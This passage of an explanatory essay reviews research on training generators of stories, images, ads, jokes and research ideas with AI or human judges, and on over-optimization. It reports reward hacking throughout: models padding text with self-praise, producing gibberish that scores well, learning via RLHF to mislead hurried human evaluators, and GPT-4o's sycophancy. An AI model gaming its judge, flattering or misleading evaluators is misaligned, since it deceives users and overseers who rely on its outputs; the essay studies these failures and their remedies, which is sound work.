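The win over Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model in 2025, is impressive, but it is only partly due to the judge, because the generator had also been trained on all those novels. Li and colleagues tested the judge's effect more directly by training a second copy of the generator by the same method but with the ordinary reward model as the judge. Evaluators preferred the version trained with the better judge 62.7% of the time. So a judge's accuracy can improve training, though Razin and colleagues are right that it isn't enough by itself. The two judges also gave feedback in different forms, which may explain some of the difference.

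In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Tencent, another Chinese technology company, trained a reward model on 200,000 human choices between pairs of texts. The model could give a high score to a beautiful slogan that broke the word limit. When they trained a generator on this score alone, the score rose further than with any other method they tried, but the texts grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on average and the generator became worse at following instructions.

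To solve this, they added a second judge, a language model that checks whether a text meets every explicit requirement. Any text that fails loses enough points to fall below the average of its batch, so training always makes it less likely. In their example, three texts have scores totaling 19, and the one that breaks a requirement scored 8. Taking 4 points off leaves it with 4, one point below the new average of 5. A fixed penalty of 1 point would have left it above the average, and training would have made it more likely.

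Human evaluators only partly confirmed this result. On 200 prompts, they preferred the new method's texts to those from a version trained on the reward model alone 45.5% of the time, and to those from a version trained on a simple average of the two judges 33.5% of the time, with ties counted separately. The abstract reports a 72.75% win rate, which matches neither figure. Both comparisons were with other trained versions of the model, so they show that the second judge helped, but not how much better the texts became than the original model's.

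### Better than before is not the same as good

A 70.5% preference over the original Qwen3-4B is little evidence that the trained model writes good stories, because the original is a small model whose stories GPT-5.2 scored at about 45 out of 100. The trained model scored 50 on the same scale, which suggests that a model can be preferred to a weak writer seven times in ten while writing only slightly better.

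Comparisons with stronger models are more informative. Before training, Qwen3-4B beat the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family in only 12.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, and the 14-billion-parameter model in 1.8%. Training with Motwani and colleagues' method raised these win rates to 40.0% and 27.9%. That is a big improvement to get from a model's own judgments, though the trained model still usually lost to the larger models, which had no such training. The method can also improve larger models. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model beat its original version 75.2% of the time, while the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, beat its original version only 54.6% of the time.

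Liao and colleagues compared their models' answers with the best of six answers from leading models, as chosen by human experts. Claude Opus 4 judged that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters beat the chosen answer 3.93% of the time before training and 11.56% afterward.

The stories give a similar impression. In one of the two samples that Motwani and colleagues print, an envoy visits a colony where humans have split into subspecies. The original model describes these mostly by their build and temperament. The trained model's details are more concrete and inventive. One group has leathery skin that protects it from radiation, another wears shimmering fabrics and speaks in melodic tones, and a third bargains in gestures and clicks. But a minister in the trained version declares that "Understanding is not a bridge. It is a mirror", and both sample stories end with the main character explaining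 the lesson. The judge's rubric penalized moralizing conclusions, and the generator had trained on that criterion for 700 steps. Because the judge is the same small model, it may fail to flag a heavy-handed moral that it would have written itself.

None of the three studies compared its trained generator with human writers. Li and colleagues' generator came closest to showing high quality by an outside standard when it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the generator was given an outline, background and characters, so it had less to invent. To test whether training on a judge's scores can produce work that is good in its own right, researchers could have the generator write whole stories from short prompts. Experienced readers could then compare these with stories that editors chose to publish, without knowing the source of each.

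## How work comes to please the judge and not the reader

The stories in Motwani and colleagues' study got worse when training on a single criterion went on too long. Such over-optimization can happen even if the generator isn't trying to cheat, because training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those the judge scored too highly by mistake.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To observe over-optimization, researchers need to know the true quality of the outputs at every stage, and paying people to grade that many outputs is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model as the "gold" judge. They used this judge, which had 6 billion parameters, to compare 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests, and trained smaller judges, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimized a generator's answers for a small judge's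 score and graded the results with the gold judge.

The small judge's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score using d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. For best-of-N the curve is

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

and for reinforcement learning it is

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Scores are measured in standard deviations, with the original generator's average set to zero. Both α and β depend on the judge. In the first formula, α sets how fast quality rises at the start, and β sets how quickly the judge's mistakes reduce the gain as the outputs move away from the original generator's.

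The first curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks where d = α/(2β), and the gold score there is α²/(4β). Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25. (These are made-up values.) The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 drafts:

| Drafts | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.38 |
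| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Stopping early loses little in this example, since 10 drafts give 83% of the best possible gain. If the judge were more robust, with β half as large, the peak gain would be twice as high and wouldn't come until about 24 million drafts.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. It then falls more slowly than the best-of-N curve, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance rather than twice. Gao and colleagues note that the reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it would make the slope infinite. The best-of-N formula is better tested, because they chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

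The gold score rose higher with larger judges. A larger generator gained less from optimization because its answers were already better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller generator's. This is mildly reassuring, because a more capable generator might have exploited the judge's mistakes sooner.

One example from the experiment is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten drafts to choose from, a small judge picked "A sponge". With 100 drafts it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored far higher than the sponge and the gold judge scored far lower. With 30,000 drafts it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold judge scored slightly higher than the sponge. Most people who know the riddle would prefer the sponge, so the gold judge is also only a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues say that their experiments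 leave out any gap between the labels and what people really want.

Gao and colleagues think most of the fall in quality comes from the judge scoring unfamiliar outputs. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge learns to reward length, and it keeps rewarding length in answers much longer than any it has seen, where extra words no longer help. If the judge's errors were noise that followed a bell curve, rather than a heavy-tailed distribution, picking high scores would always help a little, so quality might level off but wouldn't fall.

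### How much the amount of human data matters

A judge with more human verdicts to learn from should withstand more optimization. Gao and colleagues found that judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, and that more data raised the gold score, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, the largest possible gain grows roughly like

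√(the smaller of log M and K)

The argument assumes that the true quality of every possible answer is drawn at random from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model the judge has no information about any others, so at most it can find the best of those 2M. The best of n random draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above average, which is where the square root and the logarithm come from. The limit set by K arises similarly, because picking the best of N drafts uses up a KL divergence of roughly log N and gains roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations.

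Because of the logarithm, quality improves slowly as data is added. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need 1,000 to the fourth power, or a trillion, to double the gain. The formula also implies that the KL divergence should be no larger than about the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt, so a developer with little data should stop optimizing sooner.

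To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold judge and trained small judges on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small judge then picked from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score its picks reached with any number of answers. For the smallest judge, the square root of the logarithm of M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for the logarithm itself and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but it can't settle the exact formula for the smallest judge. For the larger judges, statistical tests favored the square root of the logarithm.

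Both the theory and the experiment call for caution. The theory assumes that a judge learns nothing about answers outside its data, so taken literally it predicts no gain on new prompts. Real judges do generalize (one that has learned to penalize a cliché in one story can spot it in another), and the theory doesn't explain why the formula still fits when they do. In the experiment, the researchers added data by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied ones. The experiment also used no human verdicts, and only about 7% of the training prompts asked for creative writing.

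### What images show

Over-optimization is easiest to see in pictures. An image classifier is a program that names the object in a photograph and gives its confidence, which can serve as a judge's score. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune searched for images that would score highly. They began with random images, kept the ones that raised the classifier's confidence in some category, changed those slightly and repeated. The classifier often labeled the resulting images with more than 99% confidence, but people saw only abstract patterns, such as yellow and black stripes for "school bus".

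The classifier was accurate on real photographs, where yellow and black stripes usually do mean a school bus. It could do this without learning that a bus has wheels and windows, because nobody had made it classify stripes without a bus. The researchers entered some of these patterns, which were decent abstract art but terrible pictures of school buses, in a juried student art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, and the jury accepted them.

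Four years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) got the opposite result in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They used a classifier trained adversarially, which means that a program made tiny changes to every training photograph to confuse the classifier as much as possible, and the classifier had to learn to name the object anyway. It could then no longer rely on clues that such tiny changes destroy. When the researchers started from a random blur and adjusted its pixels to raise this classifier's score, they got recognizable dogs, birds and other objects.

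This experiment comes about as close as any to supporting the direct claim. Nobody trained a separate generator, and a simple search guided by a judge made pictures of the right things. But the pictures weren't beautiful, and the starting blur already had colors typical of the category. It is also unclear how to do the same for fiction, because adding the word "not" to a story can reverse its ending, while changing a few pixels never turns a dog into a bus.

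Robust classifiers usually make more mistakes on ordinary photographs than standard ones do, so anyone choosing between them by accuracy would pick the standard one, which produces stripes. A judge's usefulness for making things depends on how it scores the strange inputs that a search will reach, and its accuracy on familiar examples is weak evidence of that.

Modern image generators start from something much better than random pixels, but they can go wrong in the same way. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Black, Janner and colleagues trained one on the scores of an aesthetic judge, a small model that had learned from people's ratings of pictures. Its pictures of animals drifted from naturalistic images toward stylized drawings, which may well be an improvement. With enough training, however, the images lost their meaningful content. In another experiment,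 a model that describes pictures checked whether an image contained the right number of animals, and the generator learned to paint something resembling the word for that number into the picture.

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a less obvious failure in a newer image generator, which was trained using a judge that predicts people's preferences. Without a KL penalty, the generator's images for a given prompt became nearly identical. Each image might please a viewer who saw only that one, and scores for single images can't reflect the loss of variety.

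### Stories that explain how good they are

The clearest case in writing comes from *Writing-Zero*, a study at Alibaba by Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025). They trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to write, mostly in Chinese. The first copy learned from the scores of an ordinary reward model. The second, called Writing-Zero, learned from a judge that wrote out principles and a critique before comparing two texts.

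The first copy learned to add long passages explaining how well the text met the user's request, whether or not it did. Its outputs had an average length of 1,872, of which 417 (22%) was explanation. Writing-Zero's averaged 1,292, of which 58 (under 5%) was explanation. The extra explanation accounts for about 60% of the difference in length. A human editor would cut these passages, but the reward model had apparently learned to score them highly, perhaps because good answers in its training data often came with explanations.

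Early in its training, the first copy also began to produce gibberish. Yet it scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark that uses an AI judge, which was the highest score of any model in the comparison, including Writing-Zero (8.29) and DeepSeek-R1 (8.55). Jia and colleagues had trained a separate reward model for evaluation, which they say agrees well with people, and it ranked Writing-Zero (3.84) above the first copy (2.83).

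The comparing judge was the better trainer, even though it agreed with human preferences less often on a test of creative writing (57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model). This fits with what Razin and colleagues proved about accuracy, but the experiment doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the two copies also learned through different training algorithms.

The human evidence is weaker. It comes from another pair of models, which had learned to write from examples before any judge was involved. On 166 prompts, people preferred the model trained by comparison 28 times and the one trained by scores 18 times, and called the other 120 ties. The difference could easily be chance. Both models did better than the gibberish-prone copy on the evaluation score, which suggests that a faulty judge is less likely to ruin a generator that already writes well, at least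 over a training run of this length.

Over-optimization doesn't require training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), Pan, He and colleagues had one language model repeatedly revise an essay while another instance of the same model gave feedback and a score. The scores rose with each revision, while human readers' ratings stayed flat or fell. This gap was larger with GPT-3.5 than with the more capable GPT-4, and larger when the writer and the judge could see the same earlier conversation. A student sets up a similar process by asking a chatbot to grade an essay, revise it, and grade it again.

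### Praise for nonsense

LLM judges tend to overrate AI prose, and Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found that some of them also overrate prose that means nothing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, a report by the news agency AFP, describes how he tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest in March 2026. He started with three plain sentences about a man who walks down a rainy street and sees a surveillance camera. He then made many versions by adding words from categories such as body parts, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

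The most extreme versions were close to word salad, with phrases like "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower a model's rating of it.

Moëll found that another model, DeepSeek R1, hardly lowered its scores when he replaced the vocabulary of famous passages with simpler words. This is compatible with Heilig's result, because a judge may barely lower its score when good writing loses its unusual words and still raise it when unusual words are added to a plain text. The two studies also tested different models, and another judge might not share the weakness that Heilig found.

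When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Heilig found its fiction full of striking phrases that made little sense. He suggested that OpenAI had trained it with AI judges that favor such phrases, though his ratings don't test this. Such training would explain a lot, but a model's writing and its taste could both come from the text it first learned from, with no judge involved. Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment suggests that the two can also change separately, so a model's ratings aren't a reliable guide to how its prose developed. Settling the question would require OpenAI's training records, or training one copy of a model with AI judges and another with human judges and comparing their prose.

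Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who wasn't involved in the research, agreed that nonsense can disrupt an AI's judgment. But he told AFP he wasn't sure people are very different, since almost any form of intelligence will have blind spots.

Some evidence supports him. In *On the Reception and Detection of Pseudo-Profound Bullshit* (2015), the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues showed people grammatical sentences that a program had assembled at random from impressive words. On average, people rated them between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound". But readers don't expect all good literature to make sense. In a study of Czech poetry, *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), readers gave modern poems and nonsense verse, both written by humans, average scores of 1.61 and 1.71 for making sense, which is no real difference. They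 still told the two apart, rating the nonsense verse as less serious. A judge that marked down everything obscure would therefore be wrong about a good deal of modern poetry.

Shevlin's comparison is fair for a single reading, but it is less comforting when the judge is part of a training process. A generator can try millions of phrases on a frozen AI judge, which will have the same blind spot every time, whereas a magazine's readers differ in their blind spots and can get tired of a trick. Shevlin also worries about processes with little human oversight, such as academic journals using language models to review submissions. AFP's report doesn't mention any human ratings of Heilig's sentences. Collecting some would be cheap and would show whether people share the AI judge's taste.

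### When the judge is a person

People do have weaknesses that a generator can learn to exploit. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on tasks with right answers, where it is possible to say for certain that an evaluator was fooled. Language models answered questions about long passages or wrote computer programs, and human evaluators with a few minutes for each task decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared the evaluators' error rates before and after the models had gone through RLHF:

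| Task and judge used in training | Evaluators wrong before | Evaluators wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge trained for this task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general-purpose judge | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models weren't necessarily correct more often. In the first row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. They accepted far more wrong answers than before, some with complete confidence.

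The models learned to mislead people without being asked to, because training rewarded answers that seemed right, and making a wrong answer more persuasive is one way to make it seem right. When the researchers used a better reward in training, the resulting models misled people far less often, so the problem seems to be the imperfect judge rather than reinforcement learning itself. The evaluators were also working quickly. They would surely have caught more errors with a whole day for each question, but most ratings that companies collect are quick too.

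A story can't be wrong in the way a program can, so these results don't transfer directly to fiction. The closest equivalent is a story that impresses on a first reading but disappoints on a second, much like the enjoyable but hollow writing that Klinge and colleagues call kitsch.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them even when it shouldn't have. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, says the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer, and OpenAI thinks the new reward weakened the influence of its main one, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

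The tests before release hadn't caught this. Automated evaluations looked good, and a small group of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good evaluation and trial results. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up really does prefer it, but may be annoyed to find a week later that ChatGPT praises every plan. Ratings of single answers don't record that annoyance.

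For GPT-5, OpenAI had a judge score responses for sycophancy and used that score in training. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model's release, warns that if training penalizes flattery the judge can detect but still rewards flattery that works on users, the model may learn to flatter more subtly. This is plausible, and a lower sycophancy score wouldn't disprove it, because the score comes from the same judge used in training.

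### Limits on distance and length

The standard remedy is a KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it did not change the gold score at any given KL divergence. It did raise the small judge's score, which made the results look better than they were. In effect, the penalty was a way of stopping early, which developers can also do by ending the training. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

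Later results are mixed. With Liu and colleagues' image generator, a suitable penalty preserved quality and variety, and the score still reached about the same level after longer training. With Motwani and colleagues' stories, a penalty removed nearly all of the improvement. A penalty limits good and bad changes alike, so it holds back a generator that is learning to construct plots as much as one that is learning merely to please the judge. It is worth using when the judge is poor and the original generator is good.

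A length penalty more specifically targets padding, a common way to exploit judges. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reproduced most of the measured benefit of RLHF with a reward for length alone. Subtracting points for length stops padding, as does balancing the judge's training data, which Fein and colleagues did with their Reddit stories. But a fixed penalty also lowers the score of stories that need to be long, and it deals with only one known fault. For example, Writing-Zero's rival could have met a length limit by shortening its stories and keeping the self-praise.

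Patches for individual faults can be even narrower. After Heilig published an earlier experiment in August 2025, he noticed GPT describing some of his test phrases as a "literary experiment", and suspected that someone at OpenAI had trained the model to recognize them. If so, that training didn't fix the underlying preference, because his later tests on GPT-5.4 found the same effect.

### More judges, or none

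An output that scores well because of one judge's mistake may not score well with a second judge. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) tested the use of several judges in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using the gold-judge design. They trained several small judges on the same data from different random starting points, then optimized for a cautious overall score, such as the lowest score any judge gave. This almost eliminated the fall in the gold score with best-of-N. It also helped with reinforcement learning, where it worked best with a small KL penalty.

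*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that judges trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so a generator can fool all of them at once. Combining judges worked better when they had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from general text), but even these judges shared some errors. Heilig's test models all came from one company, so a combination of them would probably still make the same mistake about the eschaton.

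How the scores are combined also matters. OpenAI's update added users' approval as a source of judgment, and the model became more sycophantic because that approval could outweigh the other signals. Taking the lowest score, or requiring a minimum from each judge as Liao and colleagues did for explicit instructions, prevents a high score for charm from making up for a failure elsewhere.

The same problem occurs with training methods that have no separate judge and adjust the generator directly to fit records of people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues cite Rafailov and colleagues (2024), who found the same rise and fall with these methods. The records are still a limited sample of what people like, and a generator can move beyond what they cover.

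### Comparing drafts with one another

A judge that compares drafts scores each one only relative to the others, so the scores can't all rise toward the maximum while the writing stays the same. If every draft in a batch contains self-praise, the self-praise no longer helps any of them win, and the judge has to choose on some other basis. This may be why comparisons worked better than single scores for Jia and colleagues and in Motwani and colleagues' experiment with a gradually expanding rubric.

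Comparing drafts with each other limits how much a generator gains by exaggerating a trick, but it can leave the trick in place. Once every draft contains self-praise, a draft without it will lose to the others if the judge still favors self-praise. As a precaution against this, Jia and colleagues had their judge compare each draft in a batch with one randomly chosen draft from the same batch. They discarded the batch if that draft beat or lost to nearly all the others, since a lopsided result might come from some superficial feature.

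When a judge compares texts, their order can also affect its verdict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose critiques Jia and colleagues used as examples for their judge, preferred the first text about 60% of the time, although the order was random with respect to quality. Their own judge at first favored the second text, but they corrected most of this bias through further training. Having the judge vote eight times raised its accuracy on creative writing only from 57.5% to 59.2%, so most of its errors were consistent across votes.

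### Fresh human verdicts

The most direct remedy is to stop now and then, ask people about the generator's current outputs, and train a new judge on their answers. Mistakes that the generator has begun to exploit then show up in the data. Gao and colleagues worked out what their reinforcement learning formula would imply. If developers split the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a fresh judge for each, the gold score becomes

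d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

which is higher than before by β × d × log k. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5 as an illustration. With one judge, the gold score peaks at 1.36, where d is about 2.72. Covering the same distance in four rounds would bring it to 3.24. This is an extrapolation and they didn't test it. It assumes that each new judge is as good as the first and that the distances simply add up, and it must fail when the rounds become very short. Fresh verdicts also do nothing about the part of the loss that comes from random noise in the judge's scores.

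The fooling images provide an early test of this idea. Nguyen and colleagues labeled images that had fooled their classifier as a new category of fakes, then retrained it. For photographs, the classifier's typical confidence in the images a new search found dropped from 88% to 12%. For a simpler classifier that read handwritten digits, new searches still found images that fooled it almost completely after 15 rounds of retraining. Whether fresh labels are enough depends on the judge, and developers have to run the search again to find out.

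Human verdicts on the drafts that a judge currently scores highest could be far more useful than the same number of verdicts on random drafts, because the judge's mistakes do harm when they occur among its top-scoring drafts. Verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, and Aouad and colleagues found steeply diminishing returns from collecting more. But their theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without any information about which answers are good, and they leave more targeted data collection to future work.

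New ratings can't fix a weakness that the raters share. In the experiments on misleading answers, another round of quick human ratings would have trained the next judge to rate persuasive wrong answers as correct. Raters would need more time, or help finding faults, before their ratings could improve the judge. For a short story, that might mean asking them a week later whether they still think it is good.

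## Tests against real outcomes in advertising, humour and research

Most tests of trained generators so far have relied on verdicts from another AI judge or from a few people the researchers recruited. Those verdicts are useful, but people usually write to achieve some further effect, such as selling a product or making a friend laugh. Tests in advertising, humour and research can sometimes check for that effect directly. How much such a check proves depends on who or what makes it, and on whether that checker is independent of the judge used in training.

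### Ads and clicks

The largest test took place on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, trained a small language model called AdLlama to write ads that people would click on. The model is part of a tool for advertisers. An advertiser types in a text, the model suggests other versions, and the advertiser chooses up to five texts to run.

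The judge learned from ads written by people. Many advertisers had tried several texts for one ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same, so a difference in clicks between two versions should come mainly from the text or from chance. The researchers collected about 7 million such pairs, in which each text had at least 2,000 views. They used the Bradley-Terry formula to train the judge to pick the text with the higher click-through rate, the share of views that led to a click.

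The judge picked the right text in only about 57% of new pairs, but clicks are rare and the records are noisy. Suppose two texts would attract clicks on 3.1% and 3.3% of views in the long run, and each gets 2,000 views. The worse text will get more clicks by chance about a third of the time, so even a perfect judge would match the record in only about two out of three such pairs. Many of the ads had more than 2,000 views, so noise probably doesn't explain all the errors.

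Meta then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write ads that the judge scored higher. The training objective included a KL penalty and a length penalty, which was added because the ads otherwise tended to become too long. The score rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, which the researchers attribute to over-optimization. To choose which version of the model to keep, they monitored training with a second judge trained on different data and had people compare a small number of texts.

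The trial ran for ten weeks from February 2024. Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to use either AdLlama or the version from before this training, which had only learned to imitate sample ads. The click-through rate was about 3.3% for advertisers with AdLlama and 3.1% for the others, a difference of about two clicks per 1,000 views. This was a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.0296; if the two models were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time).

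The size of the effect is uncertain. The 6.7% comes from an analysis that adjusts for each advertiser's earlier results, and its uncertainty range runs from under 1% to about 13%. Without the adjustment, the rate was 3.44% for the AdLlama group and 3.04% for the other group, a relative difference of 13%. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because Jiang and colleagues analyzed the data in several ways and the AdLlama group did better each time.

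This is strong evidence for the training claim because the people who clicked weren't judging the ads for an experiment and couldn't share the judge's particular mistakes. If AdLlama had only learned to exploit those mistakes, its ads would have scored well with the judge without attracting more clicks.

The comparison was between two AI models, so it doesn't show that AdLlama writes better ads than a copywriter. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run, so the results depended partly on human judgment. They seem to have liked AdLlama's suggestions, because they created 18.5% more variations with it (19.9 per advertiser, compared with 16.8) while making about the same number of ads. Meta's system tends to show the best-performing versions of an ad, and having more versions gives it more to choose from. Some of the extra clicks may therefore come from selection rather than better writing.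 Counting the clicks on individual texts, each shown to a random group of users, would separate the two effects.

Clicks are also only a stand-in. Jiang and colleagues explain that advertisers usually want purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. An ad that hides the price might attract more clicks but no more buyers. The Facebook users who tested AdLlama were independent of the judge, but the trial measured clicks, which the judge had learned to predict, so it couldn't detect a fault in that measure.

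### Cartoon captions

Humour should suit this approach, because jokes are short and people know at once whether they find one funny. *The New Yorker* regularly prints a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to supply one. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) brings together 14 years of these contests. It includes 1.5 million captions from about 250 contests, with more than 114 million ratings in which readers called a caption funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Each caption has about 75 ratings on average, far more than in most collections of human judgments of writing.

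AI judges predict these ratings fairly well. According to *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a set of difficult tests for language models, GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time when given a written description of the cartoon. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) compared a specially trained model with five experts on the contest, including Bob Mankoff, the former *New Yorker* cartoon editor who created it. The experts judged two pairs of captions from each of 50 contests. One pair contained the captions that readers ranked 1st and 1,000th, and the other contained those ranked 30th and 300th. The model was slightly less accurate than Mankoff, who did best of the five, but with only 100 pairs the difference could easily be chance.

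A model that ranks other people's captions almost as well as Mankoff might still be unable to write a good one. *Humor in AI* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested caption writing using a larger set of ratings from the same contest. It found that RLHF and similar training methods had clear limitations for this task. Even GPT-4 and Claude, then among the strongest models, wrote captions that were less funny than those of the top human contestants.

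Those models are now old, and the comparison was also very hard. A contest in the 2022 collection has about 6,000 different captions on average, so the winner is in effect the readers' favourite out of 6,000 drafts. AdLlama was compared only with its own earlier version. A fairer test of a trained caption-writing model would compare its captions with typical human entries, or have it write 6,000 captions and let readers choose the best.

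Researchers now often use AI as the judge. *HumorRank* (2026) ranks language models by having other language models compare their jokes in pairs and explain each choice using a theory of verbal humor. Two judges, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, produced rankings with a Kendall correlation of 0.889, meaning they put about 94% of pairs of models in the same order. They might agree this closely because they share a bias. *HumorRank* partly addresses this with a human study, in which people agreed with the AI judges about as often as with each other on difficult pairs. An AI verdict is therefore a reasonable substitute for one person's opinion, but people's opinions about jokes vary a lot.

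### Training on predicted laughter

In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Larson (2026) tried to train a model to be funny in ordinary conversation. Two language models chatted while doing an office task such as sorting a supply closet. One sometimes teased, complained or joked, and the other, the model in training, had to reply naturally in a sentence or two. A third model then continued the conversation as a participant. The more likely its continuation was to begin with laughter, the higher the reply's humor score.

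It was easy to raise the judge's score without making a reply funnier. Adding "Haha!" multiplied the predicted probability of laughter by more than 500 on average, because laughter tends to follow laughter in text, as it does in life. Earlier laughter from the other speaker also raised the score, whatever the model in training had written. Larson therefore removed a list of laughter expressions, including "lol", "hahaha" and several emoji, from both sides of the conversation before scoring it. The judge still gave large bonuses for some expressions missing from the list, such as "xD".

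A second kind of judge was meant to accept replies that were surprising but made sense in context. It used a program that measures how similar texts are in meaning to compare each reply with a predicted ordinary reply and a predicted twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words were in random order. Larson added a fluency check, which caught the scrambled replies but also rejected some of the witty ones. Larson didn't use this judge for training.

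In the final training run, the model's overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.74. Besides humor, this score covered whether replies stayed on topic, avoided repetition and had no formatting errors. Sessions that scored zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000. The humor part of the score rose by only 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target Larson had set in advance. On the scale used, that rise corresponds to making laughter roughly a fifth more likely, a much smaller effect than that of typing "Haha!". Two repeat tests with new conversations gave increases of 0.0148 and 0.0086. An earlier run that gave humor the largest weight in training produced no clear increase in the humor score.

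So the training mainly taught the model to avoid mistakes. No people judged whether the conversations had become funnier, and the same model scored humor in training and in the final tests. A larger increase in the humor score would therefore have been weak evidence of better jokes, but the small increase is more informative because the generator hardly improved even by the standard it was trained on.

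### A judge of scientific papers

Tong and colleagues needed many verdicts to train their Scientific Judge and Scientific Thinker, and they used citations to get them. They started with 2.1 million papers from an online archive and made 720,341 pairs, matching papers from the same subfield and about the same time. One paper in every pair had at least eight more citations than the other, and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. About 83% of the pairs came from physics.

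The Judge is a language model that reads two titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, then predicts which paper has more citations. During training, it made several attempts at every pair and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The researchers trained several versions from different base models. They tested each version on every pair twice, with the papers in opposite orders, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, so a model that always picks the first paper would score zero.

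The best version judged 82.7% of 1,000 pairs correctly, compared with 69.7% before training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4, a much larger commercial model. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, all published after those in its training data. The test pairs were easier than the training pairs because one paper in each test pair usually had at least twice as many citations as the other.

Citations partly measure how fashionable a topic is or how famous the authors are. To address this, Tong and colleagues tested pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on very similar topics. On both sets, the trained versions of their two main models beat the untrained ones by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the Judge had learned more than who is famous. In 88.5% of pairs of submissions to a machine-learning conference, it also picked the paper that reviewers had scored higher. Those pairs came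 from the top and bottom tenth of submissions, though, and most were far apart in quality. On papers in biology, a field missing from the training data, accuracy was 70.6%.

### A generator of research ideas

Scientific Thinker reads the title and abstract of a recent, highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. The researchers trained two versions, with 30 billion and 4 billion parameters, using almost the same method as Motwani and colleagues used for stories. A smaller version of Scientific Judge compared eight proposals for each paper. This version had an accuracy of 77.3% and was not the best one.

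After training, the larger Thinker's proposals beat those it wrote before training 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time when the starting papers were newer than any used in training. Its proposals also beat those of strong commercial and open models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) 54.2% of the time, up from 30.3% before training.

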